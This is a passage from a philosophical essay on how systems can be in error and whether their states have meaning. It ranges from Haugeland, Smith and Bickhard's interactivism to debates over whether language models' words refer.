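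(10⁻⁴ × 10⁻²) / (10⁻¹² × 1) = 10⁶

The odds are a million to one, so the program would reject the appearance about as firmly as Smith would. So rejecting an appearance is not enough to distinguish judgment from reckoning.

Smith could point out that the program only compared two hypotheses that somebody had given it. If a practical joker had pulled the cup up on a thread, the program would still give odds of a million to one for jostling. Someone could add threads to the list, but Smith denies that any finite model of the world can contain everything that might matter. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people are finite too, and they manage by thinking of new possibilities when the old ones fail. A program might do the same. Smith's other reason is harder to answer. He would want to know what had happened to the cup, but the program could print its odds and go on to the next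 picture.

Smith's condition about stakes combines vulnerability with caring, but one can exist without the other. A thermostat is vulnerable to fire but doesn't care whether it burns. A mathematician with a secure job may care intensely whether a proof is correct, even though nothing bad will happen to her if it is not. Smith seems to need caring about the truth rather than vulnerability. Threats may help explain how some creatures came to care about anything, which is one reason Mark Bickhard looks for the source of error in how organisms keep themselves alive.

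### Meaning, good thinking, animals and children

Smith wrote that most of the computational systems people build "represent the world in ways that matter to us, not to them" (quoted in Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*). He therefore accepted that these systems do represent the world, so a state can have derived intentionality, as the payroll record does, in a system that cares about nothing. Smith thought caring was necessary for something further, which he called registering an object as an object. He said this requires that there be a right and wrong for the system, and that the difference matter to it.

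Judgment requires still more. In a passage quoted in *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, Smith compares it to phronesis, or practical wisdom, and says that it involves prudence and even virtue. People can lack all of this and still have definite thoughts. A gambler may bet his rent on a horse because he dreamed that it would win. He has ignored the horse's record and his children's needs, but his belief is about that horse, and it is false if the horse loses. We could not criticise his judgment unless his belief had a meaning. Good judgment therefore cannot be a condition for meaningful thought.

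Haugeland sometimes came close to denying this. In another essay in *Having Thought*, he treated rationality as a standard that something must meet to count as a belief. When a person seems to breach the standard, he said, interpreters first try to explain the breach away, and if they can't, they stop attributing beliefs. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* replies that nearly everyone has inconsistent beliefs. A man may know that the shop shuts at noon on Sundays and that today is Sunday, and still set off for it at one o'clock. We would say that he had both beliefs but failed to put them together. Perhaps a person would have no beliefs if none of their remarks fitted together, but that is a much lower standard than good thinking.

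The remaining requirement is fairly modest. When the system turns out to have misrepresented something, it must treat its own state as what has to change. Some animals seem to do this. The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves at the last moment and runs up a maple, but the dog does not see this and barks up at the oak. If the cat then hissed from the maple, the dog would probably run over to it.

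Haugeland was reluctant to say that animals make mistakes of this sort. He imagined a bird that evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because most yellow butterflies in its habitat are poisonous. If the bird avoids a harmless yellow butterfly, he saw no grounds for saying that it mistook the butterfly for a poisonous one. It detected yellow and responded as it had evolved to. By this argument, he could still say that a bird had malfunctioned, but not that it was wrong while working properly.

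Toribio, who revises Haugeland's criticisms, allows an intermediate case she calls mindless misrepresentation, in which a system works properly and represents something wrongly but is not responsible for the mistake. She reserves the term "cognitive error" for mistakes the system is responsible for. Mindless misrepresentation seems the right description of the dog at the oak tree. Its eyes and brain work properly and it is wrong about the cat, but nobody would blame it. When it runs to the maple, it does more than the bird, because it gives up one response for another that fits where the cat is. There is still no sign that it would distrust its own eyes because of a general principle about cats.

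Babies come closer to Smith's example of the coffee cup. In 2015 the psychologists Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson reported experiments in which eleven-month-olds watched a toy appear to pass through a solid wall or float in the air. When the babies got hold of the toy, those who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it. Jasmin Perez and Feigenson found in 2022 that babies explored such a toy less if they had seen an explanation, such as a hole in the wall. The babies seem to have expected solid things to block one another, and to have investigated the toy when it seemed to pass through the wall. Smith would also have investigated himself, by asking whether he had blinked, and these experiments do not show that eleven-month-olds can do that.

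Small children probably have thoughts of their own about toys and walls long before they have judgment. Smith can agree, because he calls judgment a capacity that adults strive to instil in children, and he gives it as the reason people entrust childcare to adults. A child who has let something terrible happen might protest that she did everything she was told. Smith's point is that nobody could have told her everything that mattered. Her protest is a failure of judgment, but it is still a meaningful sentence about what she was told.

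### A reply from neuroscience

Haugeland's view implies that an account of the brain's computations could not fully explain authentic intentionality, because it would leave out the commitment to standards. A 2010 reply disputes this, drawing on computational neuroscience. It proposes that the standards for the objects a creature can represent reflect the statistical structure of the environments in which its senses evolved and develop.

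A simple case shows how that might work. Suppose someone holds a block and looks at it. Her eyes indicate a width of 50 millimetres and her fingers a width of 56. If the variance of the errors she makes by touch is twice the variance of those she makes by sight, the best combined estimate gives sight twice the weight:

(2 × 50 + 1 × 56) / 3 = 52 millimetres

Experiments have found that people combine sight and touch in roughly this way. The calculation makes sense only if the block has a single width, so that two different readings cannot both be exactly right. That assumption looks like one of Haugeland's standards, and it suits a world where the object people see in their hand is nearly always the one they feel there. Neurons could apply it without anyone stating it.

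But the statistics can also mislead us. If you look at the inside of a hollow mask from a few feet away, you usually see an ordinary face bulging towards you, because nearly all the faces people meet are convex. You go on seeing it that way even after someone tells you the mask is hollow. Your visual system has applied a standard that reflects its environment and misjudged this object. You correct the mistake by walking round the mask or putting a hand inside it, and concluding that your vision was wrong. The statistics of our ancestors' environment also could not have supplied the standard for chess bishops, so in that case the reply has to depend on what people learn.

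The reply includes an answer to the objection that a statistical regularity in the brain is not what Haugeland meant by a commitment. The answer adds "florid, self-conscious representing", roughly the kind in which thinkers know that they are representing something and can examine their representations. This describes the person with the mask much better than it describes her visual system. But it may not be enough for commitment. A man can know that his idea of his bank balance conflicts with the letter from the bank, and still put the letter in a drawer. Haugeland would say that the man has noticed the conflict but doesn't give a damn about it.

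The reply is meant only to begin an account of what enables authentic intentionality, and as such it is hard to fault. People do commit themselves to standards, and they presumably could not do so without their brains. But even if we knew how the brain makes this possible, we would still need the rules of chess to explain why it is a mistake for the bishop to be on e3. Haugeland's point holds in that limited form, but it does not follow that no computing system could be committed to anything.

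Haugeland had a separate argument for that stronger conclusion. People can choose whether to follow a rule, he told Pagondiotis, but a computer cannot refuse to run whichever well-formed program has the highest priority. He was quite confident that computational machines could not take responsibility. Yet in the same interview he rejected Searle's Chinese Room argument on the grounds that nobody had suggested the processor would understand Chinese, only that the whole system might. One can answer his argument about rules in the same way. The processor cannot refuse its program, but a system made up of the processor, the program and much else might refuse an order, just as a person may refuse one although none of her neurons can decline to fire.

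That leaves open how anyone would make a system that cared. In 2019, before large language models came into wide use, Smith wrote that no approach to AI had begun to address what constructing judgment would involve. David Chapman, who had not read Smith's book, guessed in a comment on Keer's review that the book's main point was that we don't clearly understand what caring about the world could be. Smith later admitted that human minds show that this kind of deference is possible but give little guidance on how to build it. A child who grows up to have good judgment has had a body, a family and years of correction from other people, and nobody knows how much of this a machine would need.

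## Bickhard's demand that a system detect its own errors

The philosopher Mark Bickhard bases a theory of meaning on an organism's ability to tell when it has made a mistake. A frog that flicks its tongue at a fly and misses can try again without Smith's sense of the world as a whole or Haugeland's commitment to standards, but something in the frog has to distinguish a catch from a miss. Bickhard's 2009 paper *The Interactivist Model* argues that any theory of representation has to explain how an organism can, at least occasionally, detect errors in its own representations. Animals learn from their mistakes, and they could not learn from a mistake that made no detectable difference to them.

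Bickhard calls his theory interactivism because it treats a representation as an anticipation that a certain interaction with the surroundings is available. *Interactivism* describes a frog that has two flies and a worm within reach while a hawk's shadow passes over it. The frog could eat any of the three or jump into the water. To choose, it needs internal states that indicate which actions are possible, and Bickhard thinks such indications were the first representations. An indication that flicking its tongue to the left will lead to eating is false if the frog would get nothing there. If the frog tries it and gets nothing, its next internal state differs from the one it was prepared for, and the frog can respond to that difference without an observer to point it out.

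According to many theories, the cells that fire in a frog when a fly passes represent the fly. Bickhard says that the firing only distinguishes one kind of surroundings from another. He compares it to counting neutrinos in a mine. The count depends on fusion in the sun, but only physicists who already know about neutrinos, fusion and the connection between them can learn about the sun from it. The frog has no such knowledge, so the content has to come from what the firing prepares it to do. A tongue flick can end in eating only if something edible is within reach. In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard calls such conditions the dynamic presuppositions of an indication and says that they are its content.

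Believing something about an object takes much more than anticipating one meal, and Bickhard borrows an idea from the psychologist Jean Piaget to explain what else is needed. A child who sees the front of a toy block can turn it to see the back, and turn it again to see the front. Each action makes the others available, and they all remain available if she puts the block in a box and leaves the room, but not if someone burns it. On this account, she represents the block by having a stable set of anticipations about it.

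### The candle flame and the bacterium

Bickhard derives the standard of success from physics. An atom stays as it is when nothing disturbs it, but a candle flame goes out without a supply of wax and oxygen. Bickhard calls processes like the flame far from equilibrium, and points out that the flame helps to maintain itself. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. Whatever helps keep such a process going serves a function for it. But the flame cannot switch to another behaviour when the wax runs low.

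A bacterium keeps itself going by changing its behaviour as conditions change. It swims on while the concentration of sugar around it rises, and tumbles into a new direction when the concentration falls. Bickhard holds that by swimming on, the bacterium presupposes that its surroundings are of the kind in which swimming helps to sustain it, and this presupposition can be false.

Suppose the bacterium's receptors respond to saccharin as they do to sugar, although it cannot feed on saccharin. It starts with 100 units of energy and uses one unit a second to swim. Sugar supplies three units a second, so the bacterium gains two units a second as it swims up a sugar gradient. If it swims up a saccharin gradient instead, it runs out of energy and stops after 100 seconds, even though the concentration at its receptors rises just as it would in sugar. By Bickhard's standard, the swimming was an error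 because it did nothing to sustain the bacterium, but a bacterium that responds only to concentration cannot detect that error.

To register the error, the bacterium needs another internal state that depends on the result of swimming and can change what it does next. If ten seconds of falling reserves made it tumble, it would have a chance to leave the saccharin with 90 units left. Some real bacteria do adjust their swimming to their energy levels. So a system can be wrong once it selects among behaviours according to its surroundings, but it can detect that it is wrong only if the outcome can change what it does next. Bickhard says that his minimal model already provides detectable error, which seems too generous to a bacterium without this feedback. In *A process-based model for an interactive ontology*, Campbell (2008) uses self-maintenance and error detection as two separate ideas for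 classifying systems, and the saccharin case supports keeping them separate.

It is also debatable whether the bacterium has misrepresented anything. Bickhard argues against Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence with the example of a poison molecule that mimics a neurotransmitter and docks at the same receptor on a cell. The poison can dock only because the neurotransmitter can, and not the other way round, so the case fits Fodor's account of error. Yet Bickhard says that it is at best a functional error, not a representational one. Saccharin at the bacterium's receptor seems to be a similar case. Bickhard could answer that the bacterium, unlike the receptor, goes on to select an action whose success depends on what lies ahead. That difference is real, but one could still describe the bacterium as a working mechanism in unusual surroundings, with no false view of them. Bickhard's theory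 is more convincing for a frog that can compare what it gets with what it was prepared for.

### A history the organism cannot use

Bickhard rejects theories on which a state gets its meaning from evolution or past learning. He discusses Millikan's example, similar to Swampman, of an exact copy of a zoo lion that suddenly comes into existence. On these theories, only the zoo lion's heart has a function, though both hearts pump equally well. Bickhard concludes that functions of this kind make no causal difference to what either lion does.

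Bickhard also argues that theories like Millikan's cannot explain how an organism detects its own errors. On Millikan's theory, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet is wrong because of what fed its ancestors. The frog cannot find out what that was. Even if it could, it would have to compare that with the object in front of it, and so would already need to represent the object correctly. Since animals evidently do detect some of their errors, Bickhard thinks these theories fail.

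Millikan can reply that what makes a state wrong may differ from what reveals that it is wrong. A carpenter's ruler is wrong if its marks do not match the official definition of a centimetre, but a carpenter who has never read that definition can still discover the fault when a shelf does not fit. Similarly, a frog might spit out the pellet because of how it feels in the mouth, and so correct its mistake without knowing anything about its ancestors.

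Bickhard needs this reply too. Swimming is useless because the saccharin contains no food for the bacterium, but the bacterium can no more inspect the saccharin's chemistry than its own ancestry. It can respond only to the result. By Bickhard's own account, the conditions for an action's success are implicit and have no definite limit, so no organism could check them all. His argument therefore does not refute historical theories, but it does show that they leave out an organism's ability to respond to its errors. They would count the frog as equally wrong even if it could never respond to the pellet's being inedible.

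### Does an error need something to lose?

Bickhard wants the standard of correctness to come from what an organism is doing now. He contrasts this with a toy car described by the philosopher Robert Cummins. A peg in the car follows a slot in a card and steers the wheels, so a card whose slot matches a maze guides the car through it. If the car hits a wall, the card was wrong only if the person playing with the car didn't want it to hit that wall. But a bacterium that swims away from its only food will starve regardless of what an observer wants.

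Starvation is a fact, however, and philosophers often cite David Hume for the view that facts alone never imply that anything ought to happen. Bickhard replies that the usual argument for this view assumes that new terms can only abbreviate old ones. David Hilbert's axioms of geometry define "point" and "line" by how they relate to each other, and we cannot replace either word with a phrase made of earlier terms. As Bickhard acknowledges, this removes an objection to deriving norms from facts without showing how to derive them. His own account supplies only a weak kind of norm. Sugar is good for keeping a bacterium going in the same sense that a draught is good for keeping a house fire going, and it doesn't follow that the bacterium or the fire ought to continue.

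In *From Maps to Metabolism*, a paper about consciousness, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) use Bickhard's theory to make the stronger claim that a system has values of its own only if it has a stake in its continued existence. A living cell continually makes its own parts, while engineers make and assemble the parts of a robot. Bishop and Nasuto argue that such a "tin-can robot" has nothing at stake, however complicated its behaviour.

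Bishop and Nasuto think that adding living tissue would not be enough. Nasuto and colleagues used a culture of rat neurons to control a mobile robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's surroundings and sent back motor commands. Bishop and Nasuto say that the system showed no evidence of independent agency, because the neurons lacked the body that gives their activity significance in a rat. Their explanation may be right, since hitting a wall presumably did nothing to the neurons' food supply. But the experiment is weak evidence for it, because a dish of neurons also lacks most of a rat's brain, which could explain the result equally well.

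Bishop and Nasuto also rely on the biologist Robert Rosen, who held that a living system produces and maintains all the components that do its work. They cite a mathematical proof by Rosen's student Aloisius Louie that a system has this property completely or not at all. This fits badly with Bickhard's account, which ranks self-maintaining systems by degree, starting with a candle flame, which does not make its own wick or wax. Even if the proof is correct, it concerns how a system's parts come to exist, and it would take another argument to show that only a system that makes its own parts can be wrong about something.

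Neither account restricts norms to biology. Bishop and Nasuto allow that a non-biological system with the right dynamics could be conscious, and Bickhard says in a footnote that representation also evolves naturally in artificial agents such as robots.

### A robot that recharges and a program that forecasts

Suppose a cleaning robot with a low battery searches for its charger by following an infrared signal, and someone puts a lamp that emits the same signal in another corner. The robot drives to the lamp, its battery voltage does not rise, and it backs away and searches elsewhere. Unlike the simpler bacterium in the saccharin, the robot detects without outside help that its attempt has failed, and changes its next action as a result.

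Bishop and Nasuto would say that nothing is at stake for the robot. If it runs out of power under the sofa, it stays intact and works again once its owner recharges it, whereas a starved bacterium decays. But a candle also stays intact when its flame goes out, and someone can relight it. If the flame is a self-maintaining process, the robot's running seems to be one too, as long as the robot finds its own power. Not all living things decay quickly either, since some bacteria form spores that survive for years with hardly any metabolism. The bacterium does rebuild its own parts, unlike the robot, but it is not obvious why the robot would have to do that before it could be wrong about where the charger is.

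A program that checks its predictions is a harder case for Bickhard. Suppose it forecasts the next hour's temperature, compares the forecast with a sensor reading, and adjusts by half the difference:

new forecast = old forecast + ½ × (reading − old forecast)

Suppose a program forecasts the temperature, and calculates each new forecast by taking its last one and adding half the difference between the sensor reading and that forecast. If it forecast 18 degrees and the sensor reads 21, its next forecast is 19.5. It has registered a failed prediction without an observer. But if a programmer changed the plus sign in the rule to a minus sign, the next forecast would be 16.5. The forecasts would move further and further from the readings, and the program would run just as well as before. The first rule counts as a correction and the second as a fault only because of people's purposes.

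If a mutation reversed the bacterium's rule, so that it swam on when the sugar thinned out and tumbled when the sugar became richer, the bacterium would probably starve. Self-maintenance therefore makes the difference between correcting a response and spoiling it independent of anyone's purposes, which is not true of the forecasting program. The recharging robot has some of this independence, because a robot that drove away from every charger would soon run out of power.

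### Failed expectations and false representations

Suppose the program's sensor hangs in the sun and always reads five degrees too high. Its forecasts may come to match every reading, yet all will be wrong about the air temperature. The program cannot detect this error by comparing forecasts with readings, because both are inside the machine.

Bickhard treats this kind of comparison as an advantage of his theory. Sceptics argue that people can never detect their own errors, because they would have to step outside themselves to compare their representations with the world. On Bickhard's account, an organism only has to compare the internal course of an interaction with the course it anticipated. The world still helps to determine how the interaction goes, but different states of the world can produce the same result, as hot air and a sunlit sensor do. An agent that writes its own observations,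 like the prediction-seeking agent with the delusion box, might never have a failed expectation.

Failures are ambiguous too. A frog that gets nothing to eat may have flicked at a shadow or at a real fly that moved, or its tongue may be injured. Bickhard could say that the frog's state indicated only that flicking here would lead to eating. In that case, a frog that detects the failed expectation does detect a false representation, but one that carries very little information about the world, since it does not even distinguish a missing fly from an injured tongue.

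The child with the block can do better because she has many connected anticipations. If she reaches behind the block and finds no back, she may have been looking at a picture or a hollow shell, and she can pick it up to find out which. A program with a second thermometer in the shade could also discover that its readings disagreed. To count the disagreement as an error, it would have to treat both thermometers as measuring the same air. Otherwise the readings would not conflict, just as the chess player's findings would not have conflicted without the rule for bishops.

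### Whether staying alive can make a belief true

Bishop and Nasuto summarise Bickhard as holding that a representation is correct when acting on it helps to keep the system going, and incorrect when it does not. This formula cannot be right for human beliefs. A mother correctly believes that her son is in a burning house, runs in to save him, and dies. A hiker wrongly believes that a landslide has blocked her path, turns back, and so escapes an avalanche. The formula would make the mother's belief incorrect and the hiker's correct.

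Bickhard's own version is better because it makes truth depend on the conditions that an anticipation presupposes. The hiker's belief included the anticipation that she would reach a heap of rubble if she walked on. There was no rubble, so her belief was false even though it saved her life. The mother anticipated finding her son in the house, and her belief was true because he was there.

But in these cases the belief's truth depends on whether the interactions would go as anticipated, not on whether the organism survives. These two standards also conflict in the saccharin case. If the bacterium is prepared only for a rising concentration, everything goes as anticipated until it starves. Bickhard combines the standards by saying that an organism that begins an interaction anticipates that the interaction will help maintain it. He needs survival as the standard for bacteria, because otherwise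 nothing would make one result a failure and another a success. But he has to judge beliefs by whether events go as anticipated, since many true beliefs do nobody any good, and an overpaid employee may eat better because her payroll record is false.

Perhaps survival explains why some creatures have anticipations, while each anticipation determines what would fulfil it. This is a plausible account of how error began to matter, but it is harder to apply to mathematics. Bickhard suggests that a system that tries an action three times before giving up contains an instance of the number three, and that a second system interacting with the first could represent that number. Somewhat larger numbers could be tested with pebbles. Someone who believes that thirty-eight is prime should expect to be unable to arrange thirty-eight pebbles in equal rows of more than one pebble, and two rows of nineteen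 would show her that she was wrong. But nobody could lay out enough pebbles to test a number with a thousand digits. Whether that number is prime would have to depend on what people would find if they laid out the pebbles without miscounting, and what counts as miscounting does not depend on what helps people survive.

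## Whether the words of language models refer to things

A large language model learns from failed predictions, like the forecasting program, but it predicts text instead of temperatures. Engineers divide a vast collection of writing into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token in the text and calculates an error, commonly −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the next token is "Paris", the error is about 1.61 when the model gave it a probability of 0.2, and about 1.39 when the model gave it 0.25. The program then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that "Paris" becomes more probable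 after such words. If the text had continued with "Lyon", the same procedure would have made "Lyon" more probable. Companies then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples and on people's ratings of its answers.

Suppose a trained language model prints "Paris is on the Thames". If its word "Paris" refers to the city, the sentence is false. If the word refers to nothing, the sentence only looks false, because readers take it to mean what they would have meant by it. Philosophers who think the word refers disagree about whether its reference comes from the people who wrote the training text, from the training or from something in the model itself.

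### The octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from just a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition would lead only to more unfamiliar characters. He allowed that a computer's symbols could have a meaning, but called that meaning "parasitic" on what the symbols mean to people (Nunes and Antunes, 2024, *Machines of Meaning*).

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells a newer example, which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave in 2020. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never connected the signal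 for "coconut" with a coconut. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, and they call it "hopeless" to reconstruct such intentions from the forms of words alone. On their view, the castaways' words refer to coconuts because the castaways use them to talk about coconuts, which the octopus does not do.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked about an unfamiliar object, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the castaways might never notice the change. This counts against Bender and Koller's prediction but not against their argument about meaning, because instructions that work would give the castaway a catapult whether or not the octopus's signal for "catapult" referred to anything.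 A better objection would be a case in which someone's word refers to a thing she has never encountered and knows almost nothing about.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Doing without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus example assumes that reference determines meaning. They apply conceptual role semantics to language models, so that a word's meaning depends on how the model's internal states relate to one another. In describing this reply, *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that people have concepts, such as justice and prime number, that they did not get by perceiving examples. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that one has to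 examine a model's internal states to tell whether it has meanings, because its design, its training data and the fact that it predicts text are not enough to go on. This is a fair answer to the objection that a model "only predicts the next word". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the best-known dismissal of these models, as "stochastic parrots", works only if meaning depends on things outside the speaker.

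On this view, a model gets its meanings from training on human writing, and those meanings require no deference to the world. As with the two Cassies, the view leaves out what a word is about. Texts connect King Arthur with Camelot, Guinevere and a sword in a stone whether or not he existed, but whether "Arthur won a battle" is about anyone depends on what happened in Britain some fifteen centuries ago.

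Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that not even "and" can get its meaning from its role alone. They argue that a model doesn't mean conjunction by "and" just because it moves from "A and B" to "A", and from "A" and "B" separately to "A and B", since an AND gate, a type of circuit, has the same structure. The gate puts out a 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and a 1 may stand for a high voltage or a bright lamp. This pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B can be true or false. Piantadosi and Hill could answer that a model has vastly more connections than a gate, so far fewer interpretations fit it. That helps with "and", but Arthur already has a rich set of connections. Piantadosi and Hill's view would also fail by its own standard if the relations among a model's states proved quite unlike those among a person's concepts.

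### Inheriting a name

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) describes the sort of case that the octopus argument must exclude. Luke knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from one sentence, which says that Peano proved arithmetic to be incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true only of Gödel. If ants traced the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen think the difference is due to the word's "natural history". Luke got "Peano" from people whose use of the name traces back, through other people, to Peano himself.

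A model trained on the same sentence has received a string of letters with the same history. The model has no access to that history, but neither does Luke, who would wrongly assume that it led back to the person who discovered the proof. Mandelkern and Linzen note that Bender and Koller were mainly concerned with whether a model could learn how words relate to things. A word may be related to a thing in this way even if its user has not learned how.

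If this is right, the deference comes from human speakers. They tied the name "Peano" to the man, and the model's sentence is false because of what he did and didn't prove. The model doesn't have to treat Peano as an authority, or withdraw the sentence when given the facts about Gödel. So a model could inherit a standard for its words without itself deferring to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself does.

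Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that the words refer. Luke belongs to a community that uses the name, and they leave open whether a language model does. A model converses in ordinary ways and should be good at drawing inferences from one sentence to another, which suggests that it belongs. But speakers may also need an implicit intention to use words as their community does. Mandelkern and Linzen support the case for membership with the example of Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would say that he had joined our speech community. The example makes it hard to argue that membership requires sight or touch. But Izzy presumably wants to get out, and it is less clear whether a system that produced the same messages without wanting anything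 would also belong.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that intentions are essential to reference. Against Mandelkern and Linzen, they cite Kripke's condition that whoever picks up a name must intend to keep its reference. The case of Alfred the anarchist made that condition doubtful, but their argument from ambiguity does not depend on it. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she is talking about one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that she has said something false, because she meant the animal. Both uses of "bat" have a long history, so history can't determine which meaning her word has, and in this case the audience's interpretation doesn't either. They argue that nothing in a model could determine the meaning, because the model encodes "bat" as the same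 vector for both the animal and the cricket bat.

That is true of the vector the model starts with. But Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that models form context-dependent representations, so the state for "bat" can differ after "cricket" and after "cave". When a model answers a question about flying mammals, its internal states may therefore determine which sense is relevant. If it printed Sita's sentence with no earlier text, perhaps nothing would determine the sense, but that would make only that sentence indeterminate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to every word, since any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language. An externalist can answer that the history of English has already ruled out nearly all of those languages.

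The externalist case also has a gap. The examples of Peano and Gödel, and of the liquids on Earth and Twin Earth, show that history can settle which thing a word refers to when somebody is already using the word to talk about something. They do not show that history is enough to make a string of letters refer in the first place. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a similar worry, that reference looks too thin if it is only a link from an output back through the training data to an object.

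Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggested a way to fill the gap without making models members of a community. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning although the copier intends nothing, and a model's output might similarly derive its meaning from human texts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the example but say that the copy is meaningful because the copier preserves the meaning of Carson's text, whereas a model's output depends only on features of its training texts other than their meaning, such as their statistics. To show this, they imagine a community that writes exactly what English speakers write but means something very different by it. A model trained on that community's texts would have the same weights and print the same sentences as one trained on English, so its output isn't sensitive to meaning. The conclusion follows, but an externalist can accept it,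 because the two firms' identical payroll records also differed in what they were about.

The inheritance view sensibly implies that when a model invents a historian and lists his books, the historian's name refers to nobody, even if it fits naturally into the sentence, because no chain of use leads back to such a person. The view would be false if names with a sound history of use failed to refer when a model printed them. The most likely reason would be that the model was not a member of the community, and Mandelkern and Linzen give no definite test of membership.

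### Words and the people who use them

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen as internalists, who look for meaning inside the speaker's mind. They grant that Mandelkern and Linzen's argument has some force for names and for words like "water", but call this a narrow class. They say the histories of "democracy" and "love" lead back to concepts rather than objects in the world. "Here" usually picks out the speaker's location, and it is hard to say where a language model is. "Us" depends on which people the speaker has in mind.

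Baggio and Murphy also hold, as Chomsky did, that people refer and words do not. Luke's message and the ants' trail present a reader with the same marks, but in their view the reader supposes that Luke had an intention. They ask whether a model trained on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences would matter to philosophy, even if it became as accurate and fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. They think it obviously would not. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree and explain why, since Wikipedia's text comes from people who used "Peano", while the trails do not come from anyone's use of the name. If the same output seems to mean something in one case and nothing in the other, the example supports Mandelkern and Linzen.

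Baggio and Murphy want people to be able to judge what machines write. If "Peano taught in Bologna" had no meaning apart from its readers, whether it was false would depend on how they interpreted it. They suggest that a model's summary of a physics paper can be about electrons, as it would be if a person had written it, even though neither the model nor its words can refer to electrons. It is unclear how much disagreement this leaves, because if the summary is false because of how electrons behave, then electrons have authority over it, and it defers to them in Smith's sense.

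On Baggio and Murphy's account, the deference comes from human speakers and readers, whose minds connect the word "electron" with a theory. Readers may well settle which claim a sentence makes, but not whether it is true. Peano taught in Turin even if every reader of a machine-written biography believes he taught in Bologna. Baggio and Murphy reserve a role for a speaker's intentions and picture of the world, and evidence that something in a model fills that role would count against their account.

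### Lucie's credit score

Chatbot sentences look so much like speech that it is hard not to read them that way. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) discusses a program that outputs only a number. Lucie applies for a mortgage, an AI system called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, and the bank turns her down. She asks what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her a list of about 100,000 input numbers and a network of ten layers, each with 128 simple units, joined by about 150,000 weighted connections, but none of this answers her question.

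The bank then tells her that the designers gave the network millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor, and that the program adjusted its weights until its scores came close to the assessors'. With other training data, the same network might have learned to guess people's political affiliations or favourite films. Cappelen and Dever extend Kripke's externalism to such systems, so that SmartCredit's output can be about credit risk because of its causal history. They think existing versions of externalism are too closely modelled on human beings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye report that, for names, Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can denote the dominant cause of a body of information it received in training. The system need not intend to defer to anyone.

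Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if a famous boxer is the dominant cause of a model's information about the name, the model would be talking about the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. This is a difficulty for a simple version of the theory, since states that depend on context could distinguish the two men. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that most effects do not represent their causes, a problem that led other philosophers to appeal to functions.

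Suppose the assessors whose scores trained SmartCredit always marked down people from one district, even though they repaid their loans as reliably as anyone else. The program would learn to mark them down too. Say Lucie lives there and the program gives her "550". This is correct if it means the score an assessor would have given her, but it may be false if it means that she is a poor risk. The old scores are part of the causal history on either reading, so that history can't settle which reading is right. One could appeal to what the assessors were trying to judge, but then the deference comes from human speakers by way of training. Or the bank could compare scores with repayments and correct the program, but then the bank has chosen the standard.

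In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever go much further and argue that advanced language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from what the models do, such as answering questions, rather than from how the models work inside. If they are right, models could meet the demand that speakers have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not accept this starting point. On their view, people who read a model's output as an answer are pretending, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker produced it. They call the result ersatz meaning, and allow that people can learn a great deal from it.

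### States that training preserves

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider five things that researchers call grounding and argue that only one is relevant here, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. Linking the word "football" to a stored image of a football connects one representation to another, so we still have to explain what makes the image about footballs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that this is the relevant kind of grounding but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

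The final version of their paper came out in 2026, and Coelho Mollo and Millière summarise it in a post that is also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They give two conditions for a state to refer to something:

- The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain.
- Evolution, learning or training preserved the state because carrying that information helped the system.

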